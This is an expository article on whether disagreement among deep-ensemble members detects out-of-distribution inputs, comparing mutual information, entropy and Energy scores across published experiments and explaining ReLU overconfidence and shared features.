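A frequentist asks how much a prediction would change if the training data had been a different sample from the same source. The bootstrap estimates this by retraining the model many times, each time with different random weights on the training examples. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* proves that, under standard statistical assumptions, the mutual information of these retrained models approaches the Bayesian value as the dataset grows.

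The bootstrap's mutual information has two parts. One comes from changing the data and the other from changing the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the data order. A deep ensemble changes only the seed. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* therefore compares the size of the two parts on four tasks:

| Training data | Data part as a share of the seed part | Rank correlation between ensemble score and seed part |
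|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.21 | 0.90 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| Skin lesions (900 images) | 0.55 | 0.91 |
| News articles | 0.42 | 0.96 |

The seed part was larger on every task, and the ensembles' scores followed it closely. Based on these averages, leaving out the data part removes about a sixth of the total on CIFAR-10 and a third on the skin lesions.

However, the theorem assumes that the data single out one correct setting of the weights. If they did, every run on a large dataset would end with nearly the same weights, and the seed part would almost vanish. In the experiments, it was the larger part, so the theorem's assumption does not hold for these networks. The paper acknowledges that its assumptions may be unrealistic for neural networks.

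The assumption is especially problematic for OOD detection because, if there is enough data to identify the one correct setting, mutual information falls towards zero for every input, even a carpet unlike anything in the data. The main experiments also used ordinary test examples, so they support using the ensemble to measure uncertainty on familiar kinds of input.

### The ideal case

There is a model for which the argument works as intended. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, in which the function's values at any set of inputs have a joint normal distribution. Its kernel, $k(x, x')$, is the prior covariance between the values at two inputs, and so determines how much an observation at one reveals about the other. With a single data point at $x_1$ and a noise variance of 0.01, the remaining variance at a new input $x_*$ is

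$$\sigma^2(x_*) = k(x_*, x_*) - \frac{k(x_*, x_1)^2}{k(x_1, x_1) + 0.01}$$

The first term is the uncertainty before any data, and the second is what the data point removes. A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel, which depends only on the distance $d$ between the inputs. With a length scale of 1 and a prior variance of 1, it is $e^{-d^2/2}$, so

$$\sigma^2 = 1 - \frac{e^{-d^2}}{1.01}$$

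The variance is about 0.01 at the data point, 0.64 at a distance of 1 and 0.9999 at a distance of 3. Functions drawn from this posterior agree closely near the data point, but far from it they differ almost as much as functions drawn from the prior.

D'Angelo and Henning explain that the variance works for detecting out-of-distribution inputs because each data point removes uncertainty from its own neighbourhood. The variance is therefore roughly a constant minus an estimate of how densely the data cover that region. They add that this estimate probably becomes much worse when inputs have many dimensions, as images do.

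### Why it depends on the prior

The formula gives quite different results with other kernels. The table compares the squared-exponential kernel with two others, using a data point at $x_1 = 1$. The kernel $e^{-2\sin^2(\pi d/3)}$ describes functions that repeat every 3 units, and the kernel $xx'$ describes straight lines through the origin with a random slope.

| Prior | Variance at $x = 1$ (the data point) | Variance at $x = 2$ | Variance at $x = 4$ |
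|---|---|---|---|
| Squared-exponential | 0.01 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| Repeats every 3 units | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| Straight line through the origin | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.16 |

With the repeating prior, the function's value at 4 is as certain as its value at the data point, because the two inputs are exactly one period apart. With the straight-line prior, one observation nearly fixes the slope, which removes 99% of the original variance at every input except the origin, where the variance was already zero. All three calculations are correct Bayesian inference, but only the squared-exponential prior makes uncertainty rise steadily with distance from the data.

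D'Angelo and Henning give a simpler counterexample, with only two possible models that differ at every input. Suppose one gives melanoma a probability of 0.9 for any picture and the other gives it 0.1. Before training, the mutual information is 0.37 nats everywhere. After three training examples, all melanomas, the first model is 729 times as probable as the second, and the mutual information has dropped to 0.002 everywhere, even for a picture of a carpet. Shaker and Hüllermeier (2021), in *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Quantification*, state the general rule that a larger set of possible models means higher epistemic uncertainty, which takes more data to remove.

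Whether models disagree about unfamiliar inputs depends on how the prior spreads its probability over functions, not just on the huge variety of functions that neural networks can represent. Wilson and Izmailov make the same point about generalisation, arguing that a prior over weights has no meaning apart from the functions it implies.

Researchers can calculate that prior for very wide networks, because a network with suitably scaled random weights approaches a Gaussian process as its layers widen. The kernel of that process depends on the network's design. D'Angelo and Henning used this to study exact Bayesian inference, so that poor approximations could not explain the results. For networks made of ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input, the prior variance was not constant and the kernel did not behave like a measure of distance. On simple two-dimensional data, the uncertainty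 followed the data less well than with the squared-exponential kernel. Networks with cosine units did much better, since their kernel is close to the squared-exponential one. Networks of moderate width behaved much like their infinitely wide counterparts.

They also trained wide ReLU networks to distinguish pairs of handwritten digits. The most uncertain familiar digit had a much higher uncertainty score than the least uncertain picture of clothing. These two extremes show that the scores for digits and clothing overlap, but not how often.

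A prior can give accurate predictions and still be unsuitable for detecting out-of-distribution inputs. In another experiment, D'Angelo and Henning gave the same network two priors over its weights. The network fitted the data well with both, but its uncertainty away from the data differed greatly between them. A prior that improves accuracy can also make detection worse. On data with a repeating pattern, a repeating prior had about half the test error of a squared-exponential one (0.014 against 0.029), but its uncertainty no longer showed where the data ended.

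*Noise Contrastive Priors for Functional Uncertainty* (2018) notes that it is hard to express "be uncertain about unfamiliar inputs" as a distribution over weights. One response is to specify the prior over functions directly. The paper's method adds noise to training inputs and encourages high uncertainty on these noisy inputs, in the hope that the uncertainty will extend to inputs further from the training data.

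Function-space priors of this kind require someone to choose the inputs on which to enforce them, which D'Angelo and Henning compare to training on OOD examples. *Regularized KL-Divergence for Well-Defined Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian neural networks* (2024) found that Gaussian-process priors improved OOD detection, but that accuracy on images depended heavily on the choice of inputs. Its strongest image results came from enforcing the prior on a separate dataset of handwritten Japanese characters.

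## How well does disagreement detect unfamiliar inputs in tests?

Deep ensembles did well in early tests of uncertainty, but those tests mostly used scores other than disagreement. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, for example, relied mainly on ensemble entropy. In 2019 Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues compared uncertainty methods on data that differed from the training data. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021) cites that comparison as evidence that deep ensembles generally performed best, and describes the entropy of the averaged prediction as the usual uncertainty estimate from an ensemble.

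Ensemble entropy is the sum of mean member entropy and mutual information, so a good detection result could come from either part. The usual explanation was that ensembles detect unfamiliar inputs better than single networks because members disagree more on those inputs, which raises the mutual information. Testing this requires scoring the same inputs with each part separately.

### A test on ImageNet

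Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, did this with photographs of realistic size. They trained a deep ensemble of five ResNet-50 networks, a common design for image classifiers, on 200 of ImageNet's thousand classes. The individual networks misclassified an average of 19.0% of the familiar test pictures, and the ensemble misclassified 16.3%.

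The researchers then tried nine sets of OOD pictures. One was near-OOD because it contained other ImageNet classes that resemble the 200 known ones. Four came from other collections of objects, species and textures. Two were medical, one with microscope images of colorectal cancer and the other with frames from colonoscopy videos. The last two were random noise and ImageNet-O, a set of pictures chosen because they fool a trained network.

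The table gives averages over all nine sets and the results for iNaturalist, the collection of species. A later subsection explains energy, a score computed from the logits.

| Score | Mean AUROC | Mean FPR@95 | FPR@95 on iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 0.835 | 78.8% | 90.1% |
| Entropy of one network | 0.860 | 62.1% | 59.2% |
| Mean member entropy | 0.881 | 57.5% | 52.3% |
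| Ensemble entropy | 0.882 | 58.0% | 57.2% |
| Energy of one network | 0.886 | 47.7% | 46.2% |
| Energy averaged over members | 0.902 | 43.4% | 40.1% |

Mutual information had the worst average of all the scores tested. It did worse than the entropy of a single network, which takes a fifth of the computation. The difference in AUROC is only 0.025, but the difference in FPR@95 is 17 percentage points, so a user who had to pick a threshold would notice the gap much more than the AUROC suggests.

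The result on iNaturalist is too large to be explained by random variation in training. Single networks' FPR@95 on that dataset varied by about 3.5 points either side of the average (two standard deviations), while mutual information was 31 points worse. Xia and Bouganis note that Ryabinin, Malinin and Gales had already seen mutual information do poorly at this scale in 2021. However, the experiment covers only one network design, one set of familiar classes and one ensemble of five networks.

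### Hesitant members rarely disagree strongly

Xia and Bouganis explain the failure by considering both parts of ensemble entropy, the members' own entropy and the mutual information that measures their disagreement. On most of the unfamiliar pictures, each member's prediction had high entropy. High-entropy predictions cannot differ strongly from one another, so the mutual information was low. In their account, disagreement failed because the members' own entropy was already working well as a warning.

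With two classes, this follows because ensemble entropy cannot exceed ln 2, or 0.693 nats. If the members' own entropies average 0.65 nats, that leaves at most 0.043 nats for mutual information. A familiar mole on which the members are confident but split three against two would score about fourteen times as high.

With 200 classes, the maximum ensemble entropy rises to ln 200, or 5.30 nats, so five members could each have high entropy and still disagree completely. For example, if each divided its probability evenly among 20 classes to which the other members gave none, each would have an entropy of 3.0 nats, and the mutual information would reach 1.61, its maximum for five members. In the ImageNet networks, however, mutual information was low where the members' own entropy was high, presumably because they spread their probability over many of the same classes. Given an unfamiliar bird,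 for instance, every member might spread its probability over the bird classes in its training data.

Xia and Bouganis tested whether disagreement, even when low, is slightly higher on unfamiliar pictures than on familiar ones when the members are equally uncertain. Mutual information, which measures disagreement, had nearly the same distribution for both kinds of picture at a given level of mean member entropy. Disagreement therefore adds very little to a detector that already uses the members' entropy.

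This also explains why ensemble entropy and mean member entropy have such similar results. Mutual information varies much less from picture to picture than mean member entropy does, so it has little effect on their sum, which is ensemble entropy. Where it does have an effect, it often makes detection worse. On iNaturalist, adding mutual information to mean member entropy raised FPR@95 from 52.3% to 57.2%. The textures were an exception. Their mutual information was slightly higher than that of equally uncertain familiar pictures, and ensemble entropy detected them better than mean member entropy did.

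The argument in the previous section assumed that ensemble members give different answers where the data do not constrain them, but these networks mostly gave uncertain predictions there. Xia and Bouganis point out that earlier demonstrations of the argument usually used toy data with few dimensions.

### Why ensembles help anyway

Five networks detect unfamiliar pictures better than one, even though disagreement adds so little. Xia and Bouganis propose that this is because each network is a detector in its own right, and averaging cancels some of their mistakes. If one network is wrongly confident about a photograph of a beetle and another about a photograph of a fern, the average of their entropies is less likely to miss either picture. Averaging predictions makes an ensemble more accurate on familiar classes for the same reason.

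They make the argument precise by rescaling a member's score into a probability that the input is OOD. Let $q_m$ be the probability that member $m$ gives to the correct answer, whether that is "familiar" or "OOD". Because the logarithm is a concave function, Jensen's inequality gives

$$-\ln\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} q_m\right) \;\le\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \left(-\ln q_m\right)$$

The left side is the log loss of the averaged detector, and the right side is the average log loss of the separate detectors. If two detectors give probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 that an OOD picture is OOD, their losses are 0.11 and 1.20, which average 0.65. The averaged detector gives a probability of 0.6, for a loss of 0.51.

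The inequality compares the ensemble's log loss with that of its average member. It doesn't show that the ensemble beats its best member, or that it has a better AUROC or FPR@95. Random noise was a small exception to the ensemble's advantage in the benchmark. Ensemble entropy had an FPR@95 of 65.8% there, slightly worse than the single-network average of 64.8%, although its AUROC was better.

In this explanation, the detector still benefits from differences between members, because it averages them away. If all five made the same mistakes, the two sides of the inequality would be equal and averaging would not help. But the size of the difference on a particular picture is a poor guide to whether the picture is unfamiliar.

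The explanation also implies that averaging should help with other detection scores, including ones that have nothing to do with mutual information. Xia and Bouganis tested this with Energy:

$$E = -\ln \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

Here $z_k$ is the logit for class $k$, and a higher Energy means a less familiar input. Energy keeps the overall level of the logits, which the softmax removes. For example, the softmax gives the same probabilities for logits of 6, 1 and 0 as for logits of −6, −11 and −12, but the first set has an Energy of −6.0 and the second has an Energy of +6.0. A detector based on Energy can therefore flag an input that matches none of the classes, even when the softmax makes the prediction look certain.

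Energy works only if familiar inputs tend to produce larger logits. Training with cross-entropy does not directly require this, but the pattern held well enough in these tests. Averaging Energy over the five members reduced the mean FPR@95 from 47.7% to 43.4%, as expected from the explanation. But choosing a better score mattered more than adding networks. A single network with Energy had a lower mean FPR@95 than the whole ensemble with any score based on entropy.

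Energy's advantage disappeared on the near-OOD pictures. Averaged Energy had an AUROC of 0.776, slightly below mutual information at 0.779 and further below ensemble entropy at 0.797. All the scores had an FPR@95 of at least 80%. For the skin classifier, the near-OOD pictures correspond to unfamiliar diseases.

### Pictures that make each member confident

Mutual information gave the best results on one of the nine sets, ImageNet-O. Its creators chose pictures from outside ImageNet's classes on which a trained ResNet made confident predictions. That selection removes the uncertain predictions that entropy relies on. A single network's entropy had an AUROC of 0.765 on ImageNet-O, its lowest across the nine sets.

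Xia and Bouganis suggest that members could contradict one another strongly because each was more confident on these pictures. A picture chosen to fool one network will not necessarily fool another in the same way, so one member might be sure it shows a snail and another that it shows a hat. Xia and Bouganis point to a similar effect in machine translation, where Malinin and Gales found that models sometimes copied unfamiliar text with high confidence instead of translating it, and that measures of disagreement could detect this overconfidence.

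ImageNet-O is an artificial test that is biased against scores based on one network's confidence, but a similar situation could arise in practice. If a system already rejects every input to which its classifier assigns low confidence, the unfamiliar inputs that remain will be those with high confidence. Disagreement between ensemble members could be a useful second check on those inputs.

### Smaller pictures and smaller gaps

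Mutual information does much better on the small images of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. Mukhoti and colleagues compared it with entropy, using ensembles of five networks and averaging over 25 runs. The table gives the AUROCs for both measures. Tiny ImageNet is a set of ImageNet images reduced in size.

| Training data | OOD data | Entropy of one network | Ensemble entropy | Mutual information |
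|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.944 | 0.977 | 0.972 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.894 | 0.921 | 0.913 |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | 0.884 | 0.901 | 0.909 |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 0.774 | 0.795 | 0.770 |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | 0.815 | 0.830 | 0.828 |

Mutual information beat the entropy of a single network in four of the five comparisons, whereas it usually lost on ImageNet. Ensemble entropy beat mutual information in four of the five. The two ensemble scores mostly differed by less than 0.01, so the choice between them hardly matters for these data.

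Taken alone, the CIFAR-10 results support using disagreement. All three mutual information results are above 0.9 and better than a single network's. The comparison with ensemble entropy shows, however, that a user who already has five networks gains little or nothing by measuring their disagreement instead of the entropy of their average prediction.

### Is mutual information the best measure of disagreement?

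Two papers from 2025 look more favourable to mutual information. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, tested several measures of epistemic uncertainty and found that mutual information was the best of them for OOD detection. Their measures all come from one recipe. Suppose that one member's prediction is the true distribution of outcomes. Using the ensemble's average instead of that member's prediction then increases the expected loss by some amount. Averaging this increase over the members gives a measure of epistemic uncertainty, and each choice of loss gives a different one:

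- Log loss gives mutual information.
- Brier loss, which squares the errors in the probabilities, gives the variance across members, summed over the classes.
- Zero-one loss, which counts wrong answers, gives a measure that is zero whenever all the members favour the same class.

An earlier paper by the same researchers, Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules*, adds a version based on spherical loss, which divides the true class's probability by the length of the whole probability vector. These are the AUROCs for ensembles of five networks trained on CIFAR-10:

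| OOD data | Mutual information | Variance | Spherical | Zero-one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.860 | 0.852 | 0.854 | 0.762 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 0.856 | 0.846 | 0.849 | 0.758 |
| House numbers | 0.872 | 0.868 | 0.869 | 0.776 |

The zero-one measure does badly because it leaves out how confident the members are. If five members give melanoma probabilities of 0.99, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, they all favour melanoma and the measure is zero, although their mutual information is 0.07 nats. Mutual information's lead over variance is much smaller. On house numbers it is 0.004, less than the standard deviation of 0.005 over the three runs.

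Hofman and colleagues also tested networks trained on ImageNet and on Food101, a collection of food photographs. These tests used Monte Carlo dropout and the Laplace approximation, which places a normal distribution over the weights around their trained values, rather than deep ensembles. Mutual information again came first, with AUROCs from 0.711 to 0.994 for ImageNet and from 0.971 to 0.999 for Food101. The gap was sometimes large. With an ImageNet network and house numbers as the OOD data, one of the two methods gave 0.969 for mutual information and 0.580 for variance.

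Neither paper contradicts the ImageNet results of Xia and Bouganis, because neither compares mutual information with entropy for OOD detection. The two papers' OOD tables include only measures of epistemic uncertainty, so mutual information can be the best of those measures and still be worse than ensemble entropy. Hofman and colleagues also caution against assuming that mutual information always does best, since the ranking can depend on how the OOD examples differ from the training data.

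Mutual information does not always win even among measures of disagreement. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty*, compared six measures on predictions from deep ensembles and five other methods, with ten runs of each. Two of their measures beat mutual information on all four OOD tests, on average over the methods:

- The Wasserstein measure finds the central prediction that is closest to all the members' predictions and adds up the distances to it. With two classes, this is the sum of each member's distance from the median.
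- The generalised Hartley measure takes the lowest and highest probability that any member gives to each class, and measures how much freedom those ranges leave. With two classes, it is simply the highest probability minus the lowest.

For deep ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on house numbers, mutual information had an AUROC of 0.782, compared with 0.833 for the Wasserstein measure and 0.845 for generalised Hartley. The gaps were smaller on a task with photographs of ships, where the three AUROCs ranged from 0.915 to 0.924 when the OOD pictures came from other ship datasets.

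Wang and colleagues suggest that the Wasserstein measure captures the spread of the predictions more directly. Another possible reason, consistent with the problem of hesitant members, appears in a two-class example. Suppose five members give one picture melanoma probabilities of 0.7, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. For another picture, four members give 0.99 and one gives 0.6.

| Measure | Members from 0.7 to 0.3 | Four at 0.99 and one at 0.6 |
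|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Wasserstein | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| Generalised Hartley | 0.40 | 0.39 |

Mutual information ranks the picture with four confident members as far more suspicious than the one where many members disagree hesitantly, while the other two measures reverse that order. If members tend to be hesitant about unfamiliar pictures, the other two measures should lose less of the signal.

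Generalised Hartley is impractical with many classes because the calculation goes through every subset of them. Ten classes have 1,024 subsets, but 200 classes have about $10^{60}$, so nobody could run it on the ImageNet test. Wang and colleagues also left entropy out of their OOD comparison, so their results don't show whether a better measure of disagreement would outperform entropy.

The three groups' results also differ greatly. Each group trained five networks on CIFAR-10 and used mutual information to detect house numbers, but their AUROCs were 0.97, 0.87 and 0.78. Their network designs and training procedures differed. These differences in AUROC are larger than most of the differences between measures, so comparing two scores is informative only when both come from the same networks.

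### Ambiguous familiar inputs

The best argument for using disagreement instead of entropy is that entropy falsely flags familiar inputs that are hard to classify, such as Smith and Gal's example of a digit that could be a 1 or a 7. Mukhoti and colleagues argue that this problem rarely shows up in standard benchmarks because datasets like MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 contain few ambiguous images.

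They therefore built Dirty-MNIST, which adds ambiguous digits with several plausible labels to the ordinary ones. The ambiguous digits are part of the training data, so a detector should accept them. When they used pictures of clothing as OOD inputs, a single network's entropy could not distinguish the clothing from the ambiguous digits. Entropy was high for the ambiguous digits, as it should be, but it varied widely for the clothing.

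A smaller experiment shows why disagreement might help. Mukhoti and colleagues trained five networks on data in which each input was a single number. The training labels were ambiguous in some regions, and the gap between those regions had no data. The networks gave similarly uncertain predictions in the ambiguous regions, but in the gap one network could be confident where another was unsure. Ensemble entropy was high in both places, while mutual information was high only in the gap.

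The difference could matter in a clinic. Suppose 1,000 photographs include 200 ambiguous moles, for which every member gives melanoma a probability of 0.5, and 10 pictures of an unfamiliar disease, on which the members are confident but split three to two. The ensemble entropy is 0.69 nats for the ambiguous moles and 0.67 for the unfamiliar disease, so any entropy threshold low enough to catch the 10 unfamiliar pictures would also flag all 200 moles. Mutual information is zero for the moles and 0.62 for the unfamiliar disease, so a threshold between those values would separate the two groups.

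This depends on the members making confident but conflicting predictions about the unfamiliar disease. If their probabilities were between 0.4 and 0.6 instead, the disease's mutual information would be only 0.01, and a small amount of chance disagreement about the ambiguous moles would be enough to give them a similar value.

The direct evidence for the advantage is also limited. The experiment with five networks used inputs with only one dimension, where the argument for disagreement is most likely to work. The Dirty-MNIST comparison tested a single network's entropy against a detector that estimates how common an input's internal features were in the training data. It did not test an ensemble's mutual information on the same pictures. Disagreement does not always do better when the familiar pictures are difficult. The ImageNet ensemble misclassified 16% of its familiar test pictures, but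 entropy was still the better detector.

### When each score wins

The results depend on how the members behave on unfamiliar inputs and on how many familiar inputs are ambiguous.

| Familiar inputs | Members on unfamiliar inputs | Scores that can separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly clear | Hesitant | Ensemble entropy, mean member entropy |
| Mostly clear | Confident but in conflict | Mutual information, ensemble entropy |
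| Often ambiguous | Confident but in conflict | Mutual information |
| Often ambiguous | Hesitant | None of these reliably |
| Either | Confident and unanimous | None of these |

Most of the ImageNet tests resemble the top row, and ImageNet-O resembles the row below it. The one-dimensional experiment, which has ambiguous regions and a gap, is closest to the middle row. Someone deploying a detector does not know which unfamiliar inputs will arrive. For ordinary photographs, the evidence favours ensemble entropy over mutual information as a default, and averaged Energy over both when the unfamiliar inputs are far from the known classes.

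The choice also depends on what happens after an alarm. A dermatologist may want to see ambiguous moles as well as unfamiliar diseases, so entropy's supposed false alarms may be useful. Hofman and colleagues prove that a system that can decline some inputs does best by declining those with the highest expected loss, which corresponds to total uncertainty and not to its epistemic part. They tested this with a random forest (an ensemble of decision trees) that predicted the type of forest covering a piece of land. Averaged over all rates of declining, the error on the remaining inputs was 0.234 with ensemble entropy and 0.276 with mutual information.

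When every member confidently gives an unfamiliar input the same label, the Energy score might still flag it, but no score based only on the members' probabilities can.

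## Why do ensembles sometimes agree confidently far from their training data?

An ensemble agrees confidently on an input when every member gives the same class a probability near 1, which leaves the mutual information close to zero. This can happen on unfamiliar inputs for two main reasons. Extreme values in an input can push each network's probabilities towards 0 or 1, whatever the input represents. Networks trained on the same data can also learn the same features, then respond to them in inputs where those features don't indicate the class.

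### How a network becomes certain far from its data

A ReLU unit passes on a positive number unchanged and outputs zero for a negative one. For any input, some of a network's units are on and the rest are off. While that pattern stays the same, each logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. A network has a finite number of patterns, so it is piecewise linear. Each pattern applies within a convex region, meaning that a straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it.

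Suppose you multiply an input by a growing number $t$, which moves it outwards along a straight ray. The ray can't leave a convex region and come back, and there are finitely many regions, so it eventually enters one and stays there. From then on, the logit for class $k$ is $s_k t + c_k$, where $s_k$ is its slope along the ray and $c_k$ is a constant. Putting these logits into the softmax gives

$$p_k(t) = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \ne k} e^{-(s_k - s_j)t - (c_k - c_j)}}$$

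For the class with the largest slope, every term in the sum shrinks to zero as $t$ grows, so the probability of that class approaches 1. With slopes of 0.5, 0.3 and −0.1 and equal constants, this probability is 0.42 at $t = 1$, 0.88 at $t = 10$ and 0.99995 at $t = 50$.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a ReLU classifier approaches complete confidence as almost any input is scaled up. Their theorem assumes that no two classes depend on the input in exactly the same way within any of the network's linear regions, and they find it hard to imagine a normally trained network violating this. The exceptions are directions in which the logits of two classes tie exactly for the fastest growth. Dividing all the logits by a constant, a common correction for overconfidence, only increases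 the distance at which the network becomes nearly certain.

High confidence far from the training data depends on the network's logits as well as the softmax. A ReLU network's logits keep growing there, while those of a radial basis function network, whose units respond only to inputs near particular training examples, flatten out. Hein and colleagues also proved that such a network gives all classes nearly equal probabilities there.

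The theorem doesn't apply directly to photographs, because pixel values have a minimum and a maximum. To measure how far beyond that range they had to go, Hein and colleagues multiplied images of random noise by increasing factors until a network gave some class a probability of 99.9%. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for house numbers. When they clipped the scaled images to the valid range, each of the four networks still gave at least 98.7% of them a probability above 95%. Many of these images must have been nearly white, because multiplying by 28, for example, leaves only about 4% of the random pixel values below the maximum.

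Many tables of measurements have no such limits. A glucose reading in milligrams per decilitre is about 18 times the same reading in millimoles per litre, so mixing up the units can multiply a patient's glucose value by about 18 and leave their other measurements unchanged.

### Several networks at once

Ulmer and Cinà (2020), in *Know Your Limits*, extended the analysis to ensembles by studying what happens as one input coordinate grows without limit. As before, each member eventually stays in a single linear region, though the region may differ between members. In their main theorem, they proved that if every input coordinate affects every logit in each member's final region, then the top probability, the variance across members, the ensemble entropy and the mutual information all settle at fixed values.

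A fixed value need not be a low one. To find it, we need another of their results, which requires the growing measurement to have a different slope for each class. Each member then puts all its probability on one class in the limit, so its own entropy falls to zero. The averaged prediction becomes the share of members voting for each class, $v_k$, and the mutual information becomes the entropy of those votes:

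$$I \;\to\; -\sum_k v_k \ln v_k$$

For five members, this is 0 if they all agree, 0.50 if they split four to one and 0.67 if they split three to two. A detector can therefore work very well far from the data if the members disagree there, but fail completely if they agree. Ulmer and Cinà conclude that such models can't reliably tell familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. This conclusion goes further than the theorem, which shows that the score stops changing but not that it settles at the same level as for familiar inputs.

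They also plotted the scores for two crescent-shaped clusters of points. With a single network, Monte Carlo dropout or an ordinary ensemble, uncertainty was constant over large areas extending away from the data, except along the boundaries between classes. These areas were less apparent for an ensemble whose training encouraged its members to differ.

Ulmer and Cinà leave open whether the result extends to GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that many language models use, although the two functions behave alike for very large inputs. Many transformers also use layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's values to a standard size. Networks that use it are not piecewise linear, so the argument doesn't apply to them directly.

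### An example with five linear classifiers

To see when votes differ, suppose the training data form two tight clusters, with harmless moles at (−1, 0) and melanomas at (1, 0). Each of five members calculates the difference between its two logits as $a x_1 + b x_2$, and a positive difference favours melanoma. The values of $(a, b)$ are (4, −1), (4.5, −0.5), (5, 0), (5.5, 0.5) and (6, 1). All the members have learned a large positive $a$ because $x_1$ separates the clusters. The data barely constrain $b$, so it reflects each member's random start.

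| Input | Members' logit differences | Mutual information (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), a typical melanoma | 4, 4.5, 5, 5.5, 6 | 0.002 |
| (20, 0) | 80, 90, 100, 110, 120 | Practically 0 |
| (20, 20) | 60, 80, 100, 120, 140 | Practically 0 |
| (0, 1) | −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5, 1 | 0.06 |
| (0, 20) | −20, −10, 0, 10, 20 | 0.55 |

The inputs (20, 0) and (0, 20) are about equally far from the data, but only the second makes the members' predictions disagree. At (20, 0), the members' logit differences spread more widely than ever, from 80 to 120, but all of them give a probability of practically 1. At (20, 20), the random part also contributes, but the learned part is larger, so all five members still choose melanoma.

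The members' decision boundaries lie at angles between 76.0° and 99.5° from the $x_1$ axis. The votes split only inside that wedge and the opposite one, which together cover 47° of 360°. In the other 87% of directions, the members end up agreeing confidently.

That percentage depends heavily on the number of dimensions. Suppose there were 50 leftover coordinates like $x_2$, each with independent random weights of the same typical size. For a randomly chosen direction, the random part of the logit would be about as large as the learned part, and all five members would vote alike in only about a third of directions. Weight decay would counteract this by shrinking the leftover weights. If it shrank them to a tenth of their size, the learned part would again dominate in most directions.

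Adding members would help only if some of the new ones predicted a different class. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) studies what amounts to an infinite ensemble, with a normal distribution over the weights. In two-class problems, the ensemble's confidence far from the data approaches a limit below 1, because the spread of the logit grows as fast as its average and some fraction of the networks always predicts the other class. But this fraction can be tiny. In the example, $a$ has an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 0.71. If it followed a normal distribution, fewer than one member in a trillion would have a negative $a$ and predict the other class at (20, 0).

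In *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020), the same researchers, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, later tested how much confidence remained. They multiplied random noise by 2,000 and gave it to three kinds of approximately Bayesian network trained on CIFAR-10. The average top probability was between 46% and 65%, compared with the 10% that would indicate complete uncertainty among ten classes.

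### Features that the members share

Unfamiliar photographs still have pixel values within the normal range, so confident agreement about them needs another explanation. One is that the ensemble's members rely on the same features. Suppose that clinicians photographed most melanomas beside a ruler. Any network that learned to associate rulers with melanoma would reduce its training loss, whatever its random starting weights. Five networks could all learn this shortcut and might then confidently classify a photograph of a tape measure on a carpet as melanoma.

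In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) tested whether such mistakes carry over between networks. They repeatedly altered artificial images at random, keeping the versions to which a network gave the highest probability for some class. Many of the images were unrecognisable to people but received probabilities above 99%. Some contained fragments typical of the class, such as red stitching on a white background for a baseball.

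The researchers then showed the images to a second network that differed from the first only in its random starting weights:

| Training data | Same top class from both networks | Same top class, with at least 99% from both |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 64.4% | 6.1% |
| Handwritten digits | 46.0% | 27.3% |

Two networks choosing at random would agree on 0.1% of images for ImageNet and 10% for digits, so the separately trained networks had learned some of the same features. But both networks were highly confident in the same answer for only a minority of images. On most ImageNet images, the second network either chose another class or was less certain, so comparing the two could have raised some suspicion.

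Networks of different designs shared fewer of these mistakes. AlexNet gave the same label as GoogLeNet to 20.7% of the images made to fool GoogLeNet. But Nguyen and colleagues still fooled three networks of different designs at once by evolving images against their average prediction. The average reached a probability of at least 90% for 231 of ImageNet's thousand classes, which requires each network to give the class at least 70%. This shows that different designs can confidently agree on nonsense, but because the images came from a deliberate search, they don't show how often this happens.

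Recent evidence also suggests that the features networks share come largely from training. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) compared the dimensions that 162 trained vision models use to represent images. Untrained networks also shared some structure, but it differed strongly from what the trained models shared. Shared features make independent mistakes on OOD inputs less likely, though they don't show that the models make the same mistakes.

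Epistemic collapse is the fall in measured disagreement as networks grow. Shared features are a separate cause of agreement, because they can affect networks of any size.

### When unfamiliar inputs get familiar features

A related cause is feature collapse. A classifier's earlier layers turn an input into a list of numbers, called features, and its last layer calculates the logits from them. In feature collapse, the earlier layers give an unfamiliar input nearly the same features as a familiar one, so the last layer can't distinguish the two. Mukhoti and colleagues trace the term to work by van Amersfoort and others in 2020.

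The five linear classifiers show feature collapse if every $b$ is zero. Their outputs then don't depend on $x_2$, so each member gives the input (1, 20) the same melanoma probability as the typical melanoma at (1, 0). These probabilities range from 0.98 to 0.998, and the mutual information is 0.002 nats. With the original values of $b$, the members would split three to two on this input, with a mutual information of 0.66 nats. Unlike the ReLU argument, this explanation doesn't require extreme logits.

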